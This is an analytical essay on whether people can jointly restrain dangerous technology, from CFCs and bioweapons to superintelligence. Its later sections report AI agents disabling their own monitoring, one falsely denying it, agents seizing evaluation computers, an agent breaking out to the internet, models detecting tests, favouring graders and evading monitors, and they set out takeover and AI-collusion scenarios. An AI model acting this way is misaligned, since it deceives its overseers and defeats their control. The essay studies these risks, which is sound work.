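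The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and few natural predators could digest them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards such organisms, asked researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for the work. They thought success was at least a decade away. The researchers gave up a scientific ambition rather than an existing industry, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. But nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so the restraint has not really been tested.

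### Climate change

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. Inspectors can check emissions fairly well from fuel statistics and satellites, so the main problem has been open refusal rather than secret cheating.

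Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. But the failure to restrain them is partial. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, in good part because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap substitutes for fossil fuels.

The same governments faced both ozone depletion and climate change, which makes the two cases useful to compare. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that the United States supported ozone controls early and has generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse. So a country's general willingness to cooperate cannot explain the difference. Sunstein attributes it to the costs and benefits each country saw. Magraw (2008) replies that this understates how different the problems are, since far more kinds of activity cause climate change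 and the remedies have to be much broader. The two explanations are compatible, because a problem that involves transport, farming, heating and most of industry is also expensive to solve.

### Collections of restraint

Famous cases are a poor sample, and some researchers have searched more widely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven plausible ones it has not.

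| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example with reflective particles) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local opposition and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards slowed them |

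AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how weak-looking forces can have such large effects. Regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. Blocking the use of a technology also slows its development, because builders get less practice. Nuclear plants, for instance, stopped getting cheaper after about 1970. But norms can give way quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

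AI Impacts' main reason for doubting that these cases show real resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have profited. A drug company that had finished its COVID vaccine a month sooner would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. Geoengineering is a better test, because *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring a large country at least tens of billions, so one such country could profit by acting alone. None has done so, though most of the benefit is decades away.

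If these estimates are right, societies can give up enormous benefits out of caution, and they sometimes apply that caution in the wrong place. Ethics boards delayed trials that could have saved lives, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

Grace lists other technologies that seem to move much more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics, including fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

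Her most direct answer to premise 3 is that people can coordinate without a treaty. The whole world avoids eating sand because everyone knows it does them no good. People would avoid building superintelligence for the same reason if nearly everyone able to build it expected it to destroy them. The cases differ, though, because people could learn about sand without risking the species.

Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. *Paths Untaken* argues that historians probably miss many cases, since unbuilt weapons leave fewer traces than weapons that were used. But restraint is hard to tell from lack of interest. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought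 petrol engines more masculine, but a reader objected that batteries were simply worse.

None of these lists gives a success rate, because their compilers looked for cases of restraint. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates are genuine, the rate would be 80 per cent if people had faced 200 tempting but dangerous technologies, and 1 per cent if they had faced 16,000. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to list technologies that informed people considered both tempting and dangerous at the time, before looking at what happened to them. The seven cases above don't give a rate either, because most are famous for having gone well or badly.

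### Is humanity good at coordination?

In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) describes two camps of people working on extreme risks who disagree about what the history of nuclear weapons shows. His own camp looks at the near misses and reckless decisions of the Cold War, such as a Soviet "dead hand" system for automatic retaliation, and concludes that humans cannot handle very dangerous technology. Its members tend to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40 to 80 per cent. The other camp points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and tends to put the risk at 1 to 10 per cent.

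Shlegeris concedes that he would have lost a bet on nuclear war but thinks he would have won most bets on recklessness. He might have given a 30 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would not be used, and a 30 per cent chance to various reckless acts that he thinks optimists would have put at 5 per cent. If the optimists had been 90 per cent sure that nuclear weapons would not be used, the lack of nuclear war favours their view by three to one. A single reckless act favours his by six to one, so together the two observations favour his view by two to one.

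That result depends on which bets one counts. The commenter David Manheim replied that a pessimist would also have lost bets that states would not agree to reduce the danger. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the inspection system and the countries that gave up their weapons. The optimists in Shlegeris's dialogue also distrust stories of near misses, because dramatic stories spread whether or not they are accurate. A fair test would need a list of predictions made in 1945, which nobody has.

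The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who largely agreed with the optimists, suspects that something unidentified stops bad situations from becoming very bad ones. He noted that no human-caused disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, and that survivorship bias can't explain this, because plenty of people would be left to remember such a disaster. The Second World War, which he considers the best evidence against his view, killed about 2 per cent. He applies the argument mainly to accidents, because everyone wants to prevent them, which isn't true of wars. An AI race falls between the two, because nobody wants to lose control of the AI, but the rivalry that makes this more likely is a conflict.

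The safeguard that Shah leaves unidentified may also not apply to advanced AI. Past accidents may have stayed small because anthrax and faulty reactors harm only a limited area, rather than because people were careful. A superintelligence that resisted control would not stay in one area.

Shah also questioned how much a few bad examples should change anyone's estimate of the risk. If he knew nothing else, he would give a particular technology at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction by accident. To raise that to 10 per cent, he would need evidence about a hundred times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and to raise it to 50 per cent, about a thousand times as likely. But someone who starts at 5 per cent, because AI could be far more powerful than other technologies, could reach 50 per cent with evidence only 19 times as likely.

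Another commenter thought humans were obviously amazing at coordination, because thousands of strangers cooperate to make something as simple as a pencil and no other species comes close. A third replied that the relevant standard may be an absolute threshold, such as whether people wear masks during a respiratory pandemic, rather than whether humans coordinate better than mice.

The same record of restraint can be a success or a failure, depending on how much restraint the danger requires. About 95 per cent of countries have no nuclear weapons, which is an excellent result if each new nuclear state adds a little to the risk of war, but would be disastrous if the first bomb had ended human control over the future. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power. Two plants are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulating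 AI as successfully as nuclear power would be inadequate.

Among the seven cases, only human cloning combines decades of restraint with no known breach, and few people had much to gain from it.

### What the successes share

Four features seem to make restraint easier: a cheap substitute for what people give up, violations that others can see, few parties able to cheat, and agreement about the harm. The table gives a rough judgement of each case, with superintelligence in the last row.

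| Case | Cheap substitute | Visible violations | Few able to cheat | Agreed harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success, with some cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | For states with a nuclear ally | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear states | No | No | Yes | A huge secret programme |
| Early DNA experiments | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | A short pause that held |
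| Cloning and embryo editing | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly | One known case of edited babies |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Yes, so far | Mostly | Too early to tell |
| Greenhouse gases | Only recently | Yes | No | Partly | Partial failure |
| Superintelligence | Partly | Partly | Yes, so far | No | – |

Seven hand-picked cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. But the germ weapons case suggests that agreement about the harm is not enough if nobody can see a violation, and climate change suggests that a large sacrifice can prevent restraint even when violations are visible. The features also have to be maintained. Almost four decades after the Montreal Protocol was adopted, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* names money, accessible alternatives and reliable monitoring among the things that further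 progress under it depends on. A commenter on Shlegeris's post thought that a group's ability to coordinate decays with time, and the end of New START is consistent with that.

### How AI compares

Weaker AI is a partial substitute for superintelligence. A company that agreed to stop at some level of ability could keep selling systems that write software or help doctors, as the chemical companies kept selling refrigerants. But each step towards superintelligence also brings in money, which gives companies a reason to continue. Maas observes that states and companies have more often given up technologies that took a long time to build, had uncertain rewards and could not be sold along the way. AI has these features weakly or not at all. And if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, a government that expected its rival to build it could not make do with a weaker system.

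Whether others could detect a violation depends on how developers build the AI. At present they need enormous data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and show up in satellite images. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear reactor is easy to recognise even during construction. CFC-11 left traces that scientists in other countries could measure, and they still took about five years to expose the cheating. That would be far too slow if a hidden AI project needed only a year or two.

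The small number of producers is the feature of AI most favourable to restraint. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A few governments could therefore control the supply, as they do with bomb material. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that a government could restrain the companies on its own territory, and thinks restraint between states is harder.

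This advantage could shrink, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, as Yudkowsky argued. It could also disappear suddenly if somebody stole or published a finished system, since anyone with enough computers could copy and run its files. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Inventors need money, skilled people and stable laws, while imitators already know that the invention works. That favours restraint on superintelligence before anyone has built it, although the evidence of danger is weakest then.

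AI does worst on agreement about the harm. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But experts' estimates of that risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, and nobody can measure it the way scientists measured the ozone hole. Carlsmith warns that a party that does not believe in the danger may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

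A frightening accident could help people agree on restraint. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and critics of experiments on volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. But the public reaction is hard to control. After Chernobyl, many people wanted to abolish nuclear power, though they could equally have called for better reactors. An accident with AI could lead to careful limits on the most dangerous work, or to rules that mostly affect harmless products.

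Whether restraint works also depends on how quickly it comes and how long it lasts. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity seems to have an inborn ability to come through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far, but fears that superintelligence would create new dangers faster than they can respond. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, which was still soon enough to protect the ozone layer. The DNA researchers acted within months, but their pause lasted less than a year. A pause of that length among frontier developers would be enough only if they were already close to solving alignment.

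## Whether unrestrained AI development would end in ruin

If frontier developers carry on without a long pause, the outcome depends on whether they can soon build AI able to end human control (premise 1) and whether that AI would do so (premise 4). The table shows how the outcome depends on both the difficulty of alignment and restraint.

| | Developers hold back | Developers race |
|---|---|---|
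| **Alignment is easy** | People keep control, but get the benefits of AI later | People probably keep control, though some may misuse AI |
| **Alignment is hard** | People keep control if they use the time to solve alignment, or never build superintelligence | Ruin, if the AI is powerful enough to defeat people |

Failing to coordinate on restraint would therefore lead to ruin only if alignment is hard. The exception is gradual disempowerment, which could bring ruin even if AI systems are obedient.

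Restraint is not enough by itself either. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research at today's rate, and racing developers would build superintelligence in three. A seven-year delay is just long enough if researchers keep up that rate. If half of them move to other work, ten years will produce only five years' worth of results. If their number doubles, a two-year delay is enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up, and adds that developers must "make wise use of the time we gain".

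### The technical case

When writers on this subject say that an AI wants something, they mean that it reliably acts to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in roughly these steps:

1. Developers don't write an AI's motives. They use a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the system's outputs score better.
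2. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour during training. The results of evolution were similarly hard to predict, as the human taste for ice cream shows.
3. A mature AI's preferences will therefore be complicated, nearly impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".
4. Once such an AI is more powerful than people, it kills them as a side effect of pursuing what it wants.
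5. Trial and error cannot prevent this, because humanity gets only one critical try.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give little weight to friendly behaviour as evidence of an AI's motives, because developers trained the AI until it behaved that way. Steps 2 and 3 matter most, because if training reliably produces the motives developers intend, an AI has no reason to turn against people, however powerful it becomes.

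### Does training produce the wrong motives?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, reject the comparison with evolution (*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). Evolution could shape people's motives only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like an upbringing. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, and in their view developers likewise get what they train for.

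They are right that developers have much finer control than evolution had. But gradient descent can only favour what the scoring detects. If an honest system and one that merely looks honest get the same score, training will not favour the honest one, even though it can adjust every parameter. Developers also train many systems to get high scores, so if an AI cared about its score rather than its users, developers would be getting what they trained for.

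Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that alignment does not have to be perfect. People's values differ, and most of us would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. An AI could miss the exact target and still have values within the human range. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value, such as a dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, although a child drawing from memory may forget it.

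The comparison works for what an AI knows about human values, but an AI can understand a value without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty. Developers cannot inspect an AI's motives the way they can check whether a generated face has a nose. Grace herself allows that if a system understood its situation and pretended to have the intended values, its real ones could be almost anything.

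She also questions whether AI would pursue its goals as relentlessly as the argument requires. She imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge list of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", but never looks for new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer such a system, because a relentless optimiser with slightly wrong goals would keep giving them unpleasant surprises. Many AI systems might also have goals that concern only the near future. A chess player who wants to win a timed game, for example, should not spend that time raising money to get better at chess.

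Grace describes what the world would look like if each of her objections were correct. In one description, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, and few want agents that pursue an outcome. That has not held up, since by late 2026 AI agents were doing long software tasks and carrying out hacks. In another, AI systems make plans on their users' behalf and rarely do anything shocking, which still fits most everyday use.

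### Would AI be able to win?

Step 4 assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. Grace doubts this, because people owe most of their power to society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of a mathematician as brilliant as von Neumann. We should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. The AI would also start without money, legal rights or anyone's trust, and its owners would keep whatever it earned.

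She acknowledges that her argument about brainpower does not apply to an AI workforce as large as a society. Developers can copy a trained system, so one capable AI can quickly become a hundred thousand. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks the world could have billions of AI systems in four years, all better than the best humans at everything. They would still need laboratories, factories and permission to use them, so how quickly people provide these may matter as much as how clever the systems are.

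The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge premise 1 more generally. *AI as Normal Technology*, from AI Snake Oil, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications built with them, and adoption, and expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They think AI will most likely become far more advanced but stay under human control, and that controlling it will become a growing part of people's jobs. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

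Methods have advanced very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano also cites data from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, as a sign that the pace of AI progress roughly doubled within a year. Adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in his interview *Paul Christiano*, asked why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of progress had doubled.

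Slow adoption offers limited protection, however, because AI companies can use AI for their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work. If that research produced a system able to resist control, most of the economy might still look normal.

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

The technical case is partly a claim about what training does, so researchers can test some of it on existing systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for attempts that score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied whether this training makes models try to please their grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers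 wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

That is evidence that models can have a specific kind of wrong motive, and that more training can strengthen it. But the run included no safety training, so the study does not show how finished products behave.

Monitoring is also getting harder. Developers often check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods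 cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The models were following instructions, so these tests measured their abilities rather than their inclinations.

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can detect the test. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra detected that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

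AI agents have also failed outside tests of this kind. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that agents in two further cases had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

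There is much more evidence of good conduct. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against anyone. OpenAI's models became far more obedient to their users from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery as signs of alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare and recognisably human. Christiano, who is far more worried than they are, says that the hacks and similar incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

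This record shows that ordinary methods can make AI do what ordinary users ask nearly all the time, which is a serious problem for the view that current training produces only hostile systems. It is weaker evidence about powerful AI, because the systems in everyday use have had no chance of taking over and so nothing to gain by trying. Also, if AI agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in ten million goes badly wrong, there will be a hundred such failures daily. People can live with a hundred small failures, but a single irreversible one would be enough for premise 4. It is also not very reassuring if the faults are human ones, since people with unchecked power have often done terrible things.

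### Is there really only one try?

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist and AI that is certain to win. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, whereas the history of language models shows that correction works.

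The incidents of 2026 suggest that they are right about the middle stage, since agents able to break into computer systems but unable to defeat a government have given developers something to learn from. The remaining disagreement is about how long this stage will last and whether the corrections will hold. MIRI notes that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a scenario of Christiano's in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Christiano also says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, which would mean that some corrections remove only the visible failures.

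### Christiano's case

Christiano estimates about even odds of an AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. For this estimate, it is enough that AI wants the rewards developers train it to seek, and its goals need not be strange or unpredictable.

Christiano thinks that AI could soon improve very quickly. In his September statement, he cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months, though he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better AI would then do better research, producing still better AI. If this feedback outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements and the limited supply of chips, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

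AI's sudden success in mathematics in October made this more plausible to him. He told his Toronto audience that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts more money and attention. In November he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

His explanation of why such AI would turn on people starts with reinforcement learning. Agents trained to maximize reward increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how this could escalate. If a task is hard enough, an agent's best option may be to take over the grading. If people would object, the agent has a reason to hide what it has done or to stop them from undoing it.

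Christiano thinks one of the OpenAI incidents came close to this pattern. In what became known as the Hugging Face hack, agents undergoing an evaluation ended up in control of the computers running it. In his view, this differed from an attempted takeover mainly because the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

A superintelligence with this ambition could use hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. It could also exploit the divisions among people that premise 3 describes. According to Gibbs, Christiano expects that such an AI would recruit human allies and play off groups with conflicting aims. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Coordination failures could therefore help create the dangerous AI and also make a takeover easier.

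Christiano does not expect existing safety methods to be enough. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He puts the chance that his own research centre succeeds closer to 10 per cent than 50.

His figures are consistent with these views. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and its arrival that soon would bring an even chance of takeover, the resulting risk is about 17 per cent. He puts the one-year risk at full speed well above 10 per cent. But he has no quantitative model and knows of no comparable events to count, so these numbers are only his judgement.

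The least certain step in the argument is the one from cheating on a test to overthrowing a government. Mowshowitz, who broadly shares Christiano's fears, suggests several reasons a takeover might not happen. An AI might get its reward and take no interest in further control, or decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. Any of these could prevent one takeover, but if developers kept building stronger systems in the same way, something would have to stop every one of them.

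Christiano believes that people can greatly reduce the danger. He wants developers to slow down now until they are able to slow down later, which first requires better security. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a rival stole a dangerous model, the company that built it would find it much harder to pause. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months. He also recommends common safety standards, international coordination and sharing evidence about risks. He admits that few people agree with him about the pause.

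### Would rival AIs protect people?

Competing AI systems might keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do. Dung's example of misaligned systems that hold one another back relies on this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes for a version in which people stay in charge. Aligned AI would help them monitor other AI systems, and would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world.

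In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to schemes that rely on one AI to police another. If all the systems want a takeover and see a chance to act at the same moment, he argued, none of them will interfere.

People are better protected when the systems are more independent. Suppose a takeover needs the help of five AI systems, and each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret about 3 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, it stays secret half the time. Developers use similar training methods, so five models from five companies probably fall between these two cases.

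Rivals can also cooperate at somebody else's expense. European powers competed fiercely in the 1880s and still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting its people. AI systems may not even need to communicate to do this. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) cites evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication.

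Their own concern is that AI systems can do collective harm even if each is perfectly aligned with its instructions. They imagine booking agents that reserve tables nobody intends to use, to keep their users' options open. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people are unable to dine while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants. They blame a style of training that treats the world as fixed, like a test that stays the same however an AI performs, even though people, institutions and other AI systems react to what the AI does. A city could recover from this, but the same pattern among military or financial systems would be much more dangerous, although it would not have to end in ruin.

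Barak thinks that people would quickly lose control on the current path, and that his plan also needs a limit on how fast AI improves. Mowshowitz objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak has no good way to set or enforce such a limit. Competing developers would have to agree on it, so the plan cannot replace joint restraint.

### Could AI help people agree in time?

Premise 3 might fail for a happier reason if AI helped governments find acceptable terms, draft treaties and detect cheating. Assadi, for example, suggests that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty.

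AI can help governments reach agreement in time only if it speeds up agreement more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose governments need three years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, and developers need two years to build superintelligence. If AI makes both twice as fast, the treaty takes eighteen months and superintelligence takes twelve, so the treaty still comes too late. To finish first, governments would need a speedup more than one and a half times that of developers.

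That may be difficult. Trivedi and colleagues note that organisations can change an AI system in days, while laws and institutions take weeks, months or years to change. AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but leaders still have to persuade their legislatures and let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Governments would also need to trust the AI. Christiano expects people will soon need AI to review other AI, because they will no longer be able to follow how developers build it. A system good enough to find a hidden training run might also be good enough to help hide one. And no government would want to rely on a system that its rival had built.

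People can avoid part of this problem by giving AI work that they can check for themselves. For example, a simple program can verify each step of a mathematical proof, even if an AI wrote it. Rival governments could therefore accept an AI's proof that their inspection software does not leak secrets, but a proof could not show that a country has declared all its data centres.

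## Attempts to slow AI development together

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a charity, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, and signing did not require them to give anything up. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify but did not explain how they would verify it, and no leading developer stopped. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

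Some people who took the danger seriously also disliked the letter. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it came too early. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so in his view, studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He may be right that researchers would have learned little, but governments could have used the time to work out how to enforce a later pause.

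Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Governments and companies then made two weaker agreements, neither of which had inspectors or penalties. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The following May, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

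### A statement from inside the companies

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted to help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown. OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei also wanted governments to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought laws requiring companies to disclose information were no longer enough.

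On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warn that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then advance beyond human control. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

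The statement is close to premise 3, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories gave up nothing and made no promises for outsiders to check. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where rivals need only assurance that the others will cooperate, but it does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma.

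### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had carried out the Hugging Face hack in July, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that his company would act alone in the meantime.

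OpenAI slowed down at a bad time for its business, when it was behind its rival Anthropic in revenue. Liu (2026) reports in *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion over the same period. OpenAI also accepted a new running cost for monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

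However, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for it. Some of the people Liu quotes suspected marketing, or wondered whether companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. The pause did not delay Astra for long either. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test its defences further before starting again. It also abandoned training the model involved. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed on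 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions, and neither pause depended on a rival pausing too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. These decisions show that a company in a race will sometimes stop to fix a fault it has just seen. Premise 3 concerns a harder case, in which developers would have to stop for much longer because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

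### Amodei's plan and the response

Between the two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face hack, but more capable, might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

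His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
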